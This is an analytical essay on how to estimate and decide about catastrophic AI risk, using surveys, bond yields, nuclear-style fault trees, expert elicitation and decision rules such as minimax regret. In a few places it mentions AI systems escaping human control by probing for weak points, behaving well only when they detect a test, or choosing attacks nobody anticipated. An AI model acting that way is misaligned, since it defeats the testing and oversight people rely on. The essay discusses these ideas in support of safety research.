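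The lack of a reference class and a tested theory is hard to dispute, but the claim about records is too strong. It assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions and that only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%. If both answered the same questions, and all concerned such rare events, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under either scoring rule. Someone who says 1% a thousand times should see about ten events happen, and if none does, her estimates are clearly too high. Researchers could run such a test on rare events with short deadlines, but they would still have to assume that someone who judges bankruptcies and earthquakes well also judges superintelligence well.

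Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, partly because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They add that under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who calls an event impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has reason to choose the upper end of her range.

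The suspicion about who takes part is reasonable, but the argument about the scoring rule is weaker. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. The average, 0.5%, is the right figure to report under the scoring rule and to use in a single decision. It is close to the higher figure because the lower one adds almost nothing to the average, so this isn't a bias. But 0.5% on its own doesn't show that the two chances she is considering differ by a factor of 10,000.

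People can also interpret the figures differently. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower. In their view, experts put precise numbers on vague fears, and politicians then take only a vague fear from those numbers.

### What can the numbers still do?

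A government that refuses to state a probability still has to decide, and its decision often implies a limit on the probability. Suppose a policy costs C per person, removes a share f of the risk, and V is the value of a statistical life. On a cost-benefit test, the policy is worthwhile if the risk is greater than

p* = C / (f · V)

If a policy costs each person $9,000 over ten years and removes a fifth of the risk, and V is $10 million, then p* is 0.45%. A government that rejects the policy on these grounds is acting as if the risk were below 0.45%, even if it has never estimated the risk.

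This reply is only partly convincing. The government might also doubt that the policy removes a fifth of the risk, or reject cost-benefit analysis for such decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that those who want to restrict freedom must justify their estimates, which gives a government a reason to refuse the policy without making its own estimate. But they also think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader of their essay asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, to which the reader answered that the policies should also help if it is high.

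Conditional forecasts, which assume that something else happens first, make it easier to see why people disagree. Two people may both give a 5% probability of catastrophe, one because she expects slow progress and the other because she expects rapid progress and good control. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 questions whose answers would change their estimates. As the answers become known, researchers can see who updates their estimates.

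A conditional forecast does not by itself identify a cause, as Alexander explains with an example from politics. If Democrats tend to win elections when the economy is already weak, a forecast of a weak economy after a Democratic victory doesn't show that Democrats weaken it. Similarly, rapid AI progress may be most likely when companies race each other and governments do little. The panel's 10% would then partly reflect the racing and lack of regulation, so slowing progress alone would not necessarily cut the risk to 2%.

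Low forecasts can also be misleading. As readers of Hanania's article pointed out, forecasters who expect governments to prevent a catastrophe will give a low estimate even if the danger without regulation is high. If a government did less to prevent a catastrophe because the forecasts were low, the risk could become higher than forecast. For an asteroid, astronomers can calculate the chance of impact if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no equally clear baseline, because companies need to control their systems to sell them, even without regulation.

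Forecasters can also predict smaller harms, which happen often enough to test the forecasts. On the expert panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The panel also forecast cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median forecast for 2026 was $25 billion with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress. Within a few years, comparing such forecasts with what happened will show which experts understand at least this part of the danger.

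The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) in September 2026. Every week, four leading AI models search the web and estimate the chance of harms of many sizes, and AIRO reports the median. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The human experts had given 0.3%, 2% and 5%. By July 2026 the best AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's test of ordinary questions, but that record is no better evidence of accuracy on extinction than a person's would be. The four models have also learned from much of the same writing about AI risk, so their estimates aren't independent, though their forecasts for 2050 still ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

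Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees AIRO as useful mainly for the smaller losses, which people can observe and from which they may learn something about larger ones. This works only if small and large AI disasters have the same causes. He also doubts that an accurate number would be enough. He describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast demand for computing power but did not consider that people might want it in laptops and games consoles. Likewise, an exact p(doom) would not show what form the danger takes or what could prevent it.

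Tracking opinion over time may be useful in itself. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, compares its work with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has recorded American forecasters' expectations of growth, inflation and unemployment since the 1960s. Central banks watch expected inflation partly because workers and firms act on it when they set wages and prices. Expectations about AI can also affect decisions, such as how strictly governments regulate it. But economists can judge how much to trust the survey's inflation forecasts by comparing them with inflation a year later. Surveys of AI researchers measure how worried they are, and nobody knows how closely that worry matches the danger.

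### Do interest rates contain a forecast?

Investors lose money if they are wrong, so market prices might reveal beliefs about AI better than surveys do. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in 2023 and developed it in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They start from the Ramsey formula and add the yearly hazard rate of extinction, h:

r = ρ + h + γg

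People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer (a high g) or to kill them (a high h). In both cases, borrowers must offer a higher real (after-inflation) interest rate to attract money. With a ρ of 1%, a γ of 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30% a year would raise it to 31%, and a 10% yearly risk of extinction, with growth still at 2%, would raise it to 13%.

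When Chow and colleagues first wrote, long-term inflation-protected American bonds paid a real interest rate of about 1.5%. They concluded that investors did not expect AI to transform or destroy the world within the next few decades. They also found that countries where forecasters expect faster growth tend to have higher real interest rates, as the formula implies.

The argument is more useful for ruling out extreme expectations than for measuring moderate ones. If every investor shared Toby Ord's estimate of about 0.18% a year, the interest rate would be less than a fifth of a percentage point higher. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. If every investor agreed with him, the rate should be about one percentage point higher. By 2025 the rate on those bonds had risen by about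 that much, but government borrowing and central bank policy explain the rise at least as well.

It is also hard to profit from expecting extinction. Someone who expects everyone to die in 2035 can borrow now and spend the money, but few people can borrow large sums for decades at near the government's rate. A fund can bet that interest rates will rise, but it gains only if other investors become worried before the catastrophe. Many of the largest bondholders, such as central banks and pension funds, buy bonds for reasons largely unrelated to their views on AI.

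The risk of a catastrophe that leaves survivors can lower interest rates rather than raise them. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that consumption will halve. If γ is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to people after the disaster, so they want safe savings now, and the real interest rate falls by about three percentage points. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise it by one point. A low rate is therefore consistent with a fear of mass unemployment or a global catastrophe, as long as people expect to survive and expect the government to repay them.

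In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how US bond yields moved after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas greater fear of extinction or greater hope of explosive growth would have raised them. In a standard model, the fall could mean that investors expected slower growth, or that they thought extinction or extreme abundance had become less likely. Bond prices can't separate these explanations because the model adds the effects of growth and extinction risk together to get a single interest rate.

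## Can a model of the steps to disaster stand in for past cases?

Surveys and bond prices each give a single number, with no account of how a catastrophe would happen. Nuclear engineers in the 1970s also lacked past cases, so they split a reactor accident into steps that had already happened separately, such as a pipe breaking, a pump failing to start or an operator closing the wrong valve. Engineers who know how often each step happens can calculate how often they should all happen together, even if they never have. Several research groups are now trying to adapt this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, to AI.

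### How engineers calculate an accident that has never happened

Before this method existed, officials asked experts how likely a nuclear accident was. A 1957 study for the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, estimated that an accident could kill 3,400 people if a reactor lost its cooling water and its emergency systems also failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, based on a poll of experts. The commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

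An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a break in a cooling pipe, then branches according to whether the reactor shuts down, whether the emergency pumps start, and so on. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each path, then add up the results for the paths that end with damage to the reactor's core. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives an example total of 3.8 in 100,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), or one accident in about 26,000 reactor-years.

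A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes, and it supplies the probabilities for the event tree's branches. Suppose emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if the one valve they share sticks. Each pump fails once in 100 attempts and the valve once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, then

P(cooling fails) ≈ (0.01 × 0.01) + 0.001 = 0.0011

If the pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the break and the cooling failure will coincide about once in 900,000 reactor-years. Engineers can estimate this without having seen such an accident, because they can test thousands of pumps and valves. They can also calculate that the valve accounts for about 91% of the risk, so a third pump would barely help.

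### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full-scale use of the method was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took about 60 people, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three years to complete. American reactors of the kind they examined had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record shows only that the chance of a meltdown was probably below 1.5% per reactor per year. Rasmussen's team estimated it at about 1 in 20,000, which is 300 times lower than that limit, so the case for such a low risk rested almost entirely on the model.

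The executive summary compared the risks from 100 reactors with more familiar risks. It put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, against 1 in 4,000 for car accidents. Its charts left out cancers that would appear years later. Rasmussen's team thought their probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

Critics attacked the calculations, and the commission appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but called some of the calculations indefensible. According to a summary by the commission, they could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but thought the error bounds were "greatly understated". Lewis agreed with an interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer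 Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right but nobody could check them. In January 1979 the commission disowned the executive summary. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the commission as saying it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable.

The nuclear industry defended the Reactor Safety Study's risk estimate more successfully than its error range. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a report by an industry contractor, concluded that the estimate of average risk was probably 12 times too high and at worst less than four times too low. But it found the error range too narrow by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), named after the study's report number, cites a milder industry view that the range was perhaps too narrow, though not necessarily by much.

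### What later accidents showed

Two months after the commission disowned the summary, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history *The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operator error contributed significantly to the risk of a meltdown. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks. The accident revived interest in the method, and by 1982 the commission was using it to review licences and decide what to inspect.

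The study did not cover the Soviet design of the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. Fukushima is more informative because Rasmussen's team had analysed its type of reactor. In 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. The team had assessed one reactor at a time. If the three were treated as independent, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000, the chance of all three melting down in the same year would be 1 in 8 trillion.

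The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, in which the study's figure implies about one meltdown. Leaving aside smaller and experimental reactors, five have suffered severe core damage, in three accidents. If one accident was expected, three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The estimate, which was made for American plants of the 1970s, was therefore probably too low for the world as a whole, perhaps by a factor of three to five. That is a respectable result for an accident that had not yet happened in a commercial reactor. Even this rough check took about half a century and three accidents.

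### Four steps at 10% each

Suppose a disaster happens only if four safeguards all fail, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. But suppose the first safeguard fails only in a flood, and the same flood gives each of the others a 99% chance of failing. The chance of disaster is then 0.1 × 0.99³, or about 1 in 10. Each safeguard still fails about 10% of the time, but the disaster is almost a thousand times more likely.

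Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Let c be the chance of a common cause that defeats all four safeguards, and q the chance that each one fails for its own reasons when the common cause is absent. Then

P(all four fail) = c + (1 − c) · q⁴

The table adjusts q so that each safeguard always has a 10% chance of failing overall.

| Chance of the common cause | Chance that each safeguard fails | Chance that all four fail |
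|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 900 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 5% | 10% | 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 10 |

Engineers who tested each safeguard separately would measure 10% in every row, so data on components can't show which row is right. Someone has to think of events that could disable several safeguards at once, such as the flood. In March 1975, a few months before Rasmussen's team published, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. One reactor lost its emergency cooling systems because the separate systems had cables in the same place.

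The steps to an AI disaster have obvious common causes. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report based on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that an AI model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Yet most current risk models treat such abilities as independent. Modelling the connections quickly becomes hard, because five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and there is little data on any pair.

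A model can also leave out whole routes to disaster. Suppose analysts list 20 routes, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000, for a total of about 0.2%. If they have missed one route with a 1% chance, the true total is about 1.2%, six times as high. Several workshop participants therefore thought that many current estimates of AI risk are lower bounds. That is true only if the listed routes have roughly the right probabilities. Those probabilities can be too high if analysts overlook ways that disaster could be averted. For example, a fault tree of the Soviet warning system might have had no branch for Petrov's judgement.

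Intelligent opponents cause a different difficulty from failing pumps because they look for weak points. Suppose a terrorist could attack any of ten sites, with a 1% chance of success at nine of them and a 50% chance at the tenth. A terrorist who chose at random would succeed about 6% of the time, but one who knew which site was weakest would succeed 50% of the time. If the owners then fixed the tenth site, the terrorist would look for another weakness, so past attacks would be a poor guide to the next one. An AI system trying to escape human control might behave the same way. Jackson and colleagues note that most risk models describe one typical attack on defenders who don't react.

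### Getting numbers from experts

When there are no data for a step, analysts have to ask people. They can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability judgements that is more careful than a poll.

Roger Cooke, an American mathematician who worked in the Netherlands, developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The analyst knows the answers and the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. An expert's weight is

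weight = statistical accuracy × information

Information is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would score at least as badly by chance. On 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert expects one true answer below her range, one above it and 18 inside, split evenly around her middle values. An expert with one below, one above and the other 18 split eight and ten around her middle values has an accuracy score of about 0.97. An expert with five below, five above and ten inside scores about 0.0001. He would need ranges thousands of times more informative to get the same weight, and he gets no weight if his accuracy score is below a chosen cut-off.

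Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, tested the method on 33 professional studies. They set the weights with some of the test questions and checked the results on the rest. On a score that combines accuracy and information, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Most of the gain came from narrower ranges, and statistical accuracy alone was somewhat worse than with equal weights. That trade-off is reasonable for a volcano or a bridge but less attractive for a catastrophe, where a range that is too narrow may be the most dangerous mistake, as the Lewis committee thought it was for reactors.

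The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) relies on discussion instead of weights. Each expert privately gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the probability that the truth lies within the range. The experts then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss the differences with a facilitator and privately answer again. The facilitator averages the second answers. In *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018), Victoria Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people, in eight groups, to predict 14 quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The group averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and discussion improved the estimates further, partly because it showed that people had read the questions differently.

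Both methods therefore seem to improve accuracy on questions whose answers can later be checked. To use Cooke's method for AI, analysts could ask experts how many cyberattacks of a certain kind happened last year, but good answers might be little evidence that the experts can judge whether an AI system could escape human control. Jackson and colleagues add that few people understand both AI and the field in which it might do harm. Some researchers have tried using AI models in place of experts. This is cheap, but the systems being assessed would then help estimate their own danger.

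### Models of AI disasters

The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act already calls on developers of the most advanced AI systems to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define these methods.

Researchers can learn from a model of the steps to disaster before they attach numbers to it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, and sudden and gradual loss of control. Each map runs from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass illness and death. Chin uses the maps, without estimating probabilities, to find measures that could interrupt each step. The maps could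 still help a government that rejects every published p(doom), if it accepts the sequence of steps.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on disasters that nobody has identified. It divides events into those people have observed, those people have imagined and those nobody has imagined yet. It proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate each one's likelihood and cost. The separation matters because people who have written a vivid story may come to believe it, while the underwriters are free to judge it nearly impossible.

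They model this on an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. One scenario places a car bomb with radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta and gives the wind speed, from which insurers estimate their losses. The exercise is a stress test and only a partial precedent, because the Treasury does not ask how likely the attack is.

Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what an analyst misses by considering only disasters that have already happened. If a type of disaster occurs λ times a year, costs ξ each time, and the analyst would have thought of it anyway with probability π, the expected loss is too low by

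(1 − π) · λ · ξ

For a $50 billion disaster that comes once a century, the expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst with a one in five chance of thinking of it would miss $400 million of that on average. The formula assumes that the underwriters' own estimates are right on average, and nobody can check this for events that have never happened. A detailed scenario can also seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues recognise other limits, such as disasters that trigger one another and scenario writers who share the same blind spots. They also suggest keeping some scenarios secret, since a hostile AI system might prefer a method of attack that nobody had written down.

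Jackson and colleagues describe a project that tries to estimate the risk from whole attacks. It multiplies how often people attempt an attack, how likely an attempt is to get through every step, and how much damage a successful attack does. The researchers use test results and expert judgement to estimate how much AI changes each part. Small changes at each step can compound, so if AI raised the chance of success at each of four steps from 10% to 15%, attacks would succeed about five times as often.

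The inputs are the weak point. Test results show that an AI system can do something, but not how often someone will use it to do harm. Incident reports seldom record whether the attacker used AI. There have been no AI catastrophes to compare with the model's final result, so Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of the model instead. Some companies already run trials that measure how much better novices do at a hacking task with an AI system than without one. Such trials could give AI researchers something like the engineers' data on pumps, at least for the steps that people carry out. They would be much harder to design for an AI system that behaved well only when it detected a test.

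### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

Biological weapons are one of the few areas in which researchers have asked many specialists about both the danger and the safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, with 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated how that probability would change if AI acquired certain abilities and if governments and companies took certain precautions.

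| Scenario | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

One set of safeguards requires companies to keep their most advanced models' weights (the numbers that make a model work) private and to stop users from tricking the models into giving dangerous help. The other requires companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA in the major economies to screen customers and orders for suspicious requests. In the influenza scenario, the two sets together remove about 90% of the risk that AI adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The generalist forecasters gave similar estimates of how much AI would add to the risk.

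The condition in the table's second row was already close to being met. Most participants thought AI would not match the best virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, according to tests the institute ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Without contradicting themselves, a forecaster who gave the median answers could have put the chance of AI passing the test by early 2026 at one in five at most (0.3% divided by 1.5%).

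An expert who stands by her answers should therefore have raised her estimate for 2028 towards 1.5%. She might instead decide that passing the test means less than she had assumed, since it measures advice about experiments and not whether a novice can carry them out. Either way, splitting the forecast into steps has helped, because a test result can now replace the experts' mistaken prediction of how fast AI would improve. The forecast still relies on their judgement of how such an AI would change the risk, but that question is closer to their own field.

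### Better at ranking safeguards than at stating the total

The experts' 90% figure does not depend on the level of risk. If all four probabilities in the table were three times too high, the safeguards would still remove about 90% of the increase. In a chain of independent steps, halving the chance of any one step halves the total probability, whether that is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. This is why Jackson and colleagues think two models can give very different estimates of the expected damage and still lead to the same choice of safeguard.

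The reactor study fits this pattern. Reviewers could not say whether its overall risk estimate was too high or too low, but it had drawn attention to small leaks and operator error before the Three Mile Island accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, the method became more useful once officials used it to make reactors safer instead of trying to prove that they were already safe.

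A ranking of safeguards can still be wrong if the model's errors affect some pathways more than others. Suppose a model gives misuse of AI a 1% chance of causing a disaster and loss of control a 0.1% chance. One safeguard would halve the risk from misuse, and another would remove 90% of the risk from loss of control. The first looks better because it reduces risk by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for the second. If both estimates are ten times too high, the first is still better. But if loss of control is really as likely as misuse, at 1%, the second is better because it removes 0.9 points. Researchers have the least evidence about loss of control, so errors of this size are easy to imagine.

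Hidden dependence between safeguards can also reverse the ranking of ways to reduce risk. In the example with four safeguards, adding a fifth that also fails 10% of the time cuts the risk tenfold if all the failures are independent. If there is a 1% chance of a flood that defeats all of them, the fifth safeguard lowers the risk only from 1.007% to 1.001%, while halving the chance of the flood would halve the risk. At Fukushima, an extra backup generator would not have prevented the disaster if it had been in the same basement as the others.

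The models are therefore more useful for comparing safeguards along a pathway that specialists understand, such as the route from an AI model's advice to an order for synthetic DNA, than for comparing its risk with that of losing control of AI. They are least useful for estimating the total risk, which a government needs some idea of to decide how much to spend on safety or whether to allow a system at all. A lower bound on the total can justify action but can't show that a system is safe enough. A very low estimate may also come from a faulty calculation, as with the one-in-a-billion safety reports.

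## How can one decide without agreed probabilities?

Specialists may never agree on the total risk from AI or from extreme warming, but governments still have to decide what to permit. Economists and philosophers have proposed decision rules for such cases, some of which use no probabilities. Engineers and planners have developed other methods, mostly for floods and water shortages.

### Three rules and one table

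Suppose a government can let developers proceed with a new technology, let them proceed with safeguards, or halt the work. The technology may turn out to be benign, damaging or ruinous. The table gives the value to society of each combination of choice and outcome, in arbitrary units.

| Choice | Benign | Damaging | Ruinous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −50 | −200 |
| Proceed with safeguards | 70 | 10 | −60 |
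| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let w(c, s) be the value of choice c when s is the true state of the world, and p(s) the probability of that state. The standard rule, on which cost-benefit analysis relies, is to maximise expected utility:

choose c to maximise Σ p(s) · w(c, s)

With probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, proceeding is worth 90 − 4.5 − 2 = 83.5, safeguards are worth 63.3 and halting is worth 0. By this rule, the government should proceed.

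The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out two rules for people who have no credible probabilities. Maximin looks only at the worst result of each choice:

choose c to maximise min_s w(c, s)

The worst results are −200, −60 and 0, so halting is the maximin choice. It would still be if the chance of ruin were one in a billion.

Minimax regret compares each result with the best that any available choice d could have achieved in the same state:

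choose c to minimise max_s [max_d w(d, s) − w(c, s)]

The expression in brackets is the regret. Halting's largest regret is 100, the gain it misses in the benign state. In the ruinous state, proceeding does 200 worse than halting, and safeguards do 60 worse. Safeguards have the smallest maximum regret, so this rule chooses them. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, trace the idea to a 1951 book review in which the statistician Leonard Savage objected to maximin's pessimism. They add that decision theory does not show any of the three rules to be more intelligent than the others.

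Multiplying the two ruinous losses by 100, to −20,000 and −6,000, gives expected values of −114.5 for proceeding, 3.9 for safeguards and 0 for halting. Safeguards therefore narrowly become the best choice under the expected-utility rule. Halting becomes the best choice under minimax regret, because the largest regret from safeguards is now 6,000.

With losses this large, decisions based on expected utility depend heavily on the probability of ruin. If the benign state stays ten times as likely as the damaging one, proceeding is best when the chance of ruin is below about 0.16%, and halting is best when it is above about 1.1%. Yann LeCun's estimate for AI is below this range and Geoffrey Hinton's is far above it, so they could agree on every number in the table and still recommend opposite policies.

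Halting can also end in ruin. Suppose there is a fourth state in which a pandemic arrives that only the new technology could have stopped. In that state, proceeding is worth 100, safeguards 70 and halting −20,000. The worst result of halting is now worse than that of safeguards, so safeguards are the best option under both maximin and minimax regret. If the fourth state has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the probability of the benign state falls by the same amount, safeguards also have the highest expected utility.

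| Version of the table | Expected utility | Minimax regret | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original losses | Proceed | Safeguards | Halt |
| Ruinous losses 100 times larger | Safeguards | Halt | Halt |
| The same, with halting also risking ruin | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The two rules that ignore probability would lead to the same choice even if the chance of a pandemic were one in a trillion. Anyone who adds a state to the list can therefore change the decision, and Dominitz and Manski warn that the choice can vary markedly with the states listed. Manski adds that decision theory assumes a complete list and doesn't address outcomes nobody has thought of. This is a serious gap for AI. If all three choices could end in extinction, with the same loss, maximin would rank them equally.

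Minimax regret has a stranger weakness, because adding an option that nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. For example, the original table could also include a reckless crash programme worth 300 in the benign state, −1,000 in the damaging state and −5,000 in the ruinous one. The programme would not be chosen under the rule, but its possible gain of 300 would raise the largest regret from safeguards to 230. The largest regret from proceeding would stay at 200, so under minimax regret the government should now proceed without safeguards.

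### Using a range of probabilities

People often know something about the odds without being able to agree on a figure. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), proposed calculating the expected utility of each choice under every probability distribution in a plausible set P, and then judging the choice by the lowest result:

V(c) = min over p in P of E_p[w(c)]

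In the original table, suppose the plausible chance of ruin runs from 1% to 20%, again with the benign state ten times as likely as the damaging one. At 20%, proceeding is worth 29.1 and safeguards are worth 39.6, so safeguards are better under the rule. The rule would be ordinary expected utility if P contained only one distribution, and maximin if P contained every possible distribution. Somebody still has to decide which estimates are plausible enough to include, and a single extreme estimate can determine the answer.

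Smooth ambiguity aversion is less extreme because it counts all the distributions, not just the worst. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) credits the model to Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji and considers it the closest in spirit to ordinary expected utility. Each distribution p receives a weight μ(p), and

V(c) = Σ μ(p) · φ(E_p[w(c)])

The function φ rises more slowly as its input grows, so a choice loses value if its expected utility differs a lot from one distribution to another. Suppose the government gives equal weight to a 1% and a 20% chance of ruin. The simple average of the two expected utilities is 56.3 for proceeding and 51.5 for safeguards. If φ is the logarithm, proceeding is as good as a certain 49.3 and safeguards are as good as a certain 50.1, so safeguards are slightly better. But the weights are also probabilities, and people who disagree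 about the risk of AI will probably disagree about the weights too.

Many people dislike unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity. *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (2022) reports an experiment in which participants in the 2015 Paris climate conference were averse to ambiguity on average. Economists still disagree about whether this is a good reason for governments to act the same way. *Model Uncertainty in Climate Change Economics* (Berger and Marinacci, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty about which model is right from the possibility that all of them are wrong. Adding more distributions helps only with the first.

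### What minimax regret recommends for the climate

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* applies minimax regret to 100 models of the climate and the economy. Lisa Rennels and colleagues found the best emissions path for each model, then tested all 100 paths in all 100 models. The path with the smallest maximum regret reached net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. The path that maximised average welfare, with every model weighted equally, reached net zero nearly 30 years later. Peak warming on the minimax-regret path ranged from 1.8 to 2.6°C, depending on the model, compared with up to 5°C across all the paths.

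The rule favours fast cuts because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much caused roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting the same amount too little. For the largest regrets, it was about fifteen times as much.

Most of the largest regrets came from damage functions in which heat permanently slows economic growth, and these functions have the least reliable projections. A version that minimised average regret also reached zero in 2050, so the result might not depend on a few extreme models. But with equal weights and the same scale, minimising average regret is mathematically the same as maximising average welfare, so the 30-year gap may come partly from how the paper measures regret, or from its restriction to 100 candidate paths. The evidence that doing too little is the worse mistake seems stronger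 than the evidence for reaching zero in exactly 2050.

Minimax regret can also help with disputes about values. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) treated both the discount rate and the right climate model as unknown, and found that minimax regret led to a discount rate of about 2%. At that rate, preventing $1 trillion of damage in 200 years is worth about $19 billion today, which is much closer to the value at Stern's rate than to the value at Nordhaus's.

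When a decision can be divided, minimax regret favors splitting resources between the options. Suppose a government can fund two lines of AI safety research, one yielding between 20 and 60 units of benefit and the other between 0 and 100. Maximin puts all the money into the first, which guarantees 20. By Manski's formula, minimax regret puts 57% into the second and the rest into the first, which cuts the largest possible regret to about 34. A research budget can be split this way, but nobody can limit the release of a dangerous AI system to part of the world if the system can copy itself elsewhere.

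### The precautionary principle

Laws and treaties often deal with unknown odds through the precautionary principle. Under the mild form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger forms require anyone proposing an activity to show that it is safe.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strong forms but defends a version limited to catastrophes. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he argues that regulators should use probabilities when they can estimate them, and take full account of unlikely disasters. When they can't, and one option's worst outcome is far worse than the others', they may have reason to follow maximin. They should also consider what the precaution costs and what new dangers it creates. In the table, Sunstein's version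 makes the case for halting stronger when the ruinous loss is 20,000 than when it is 200, though the gain forgone is the same.

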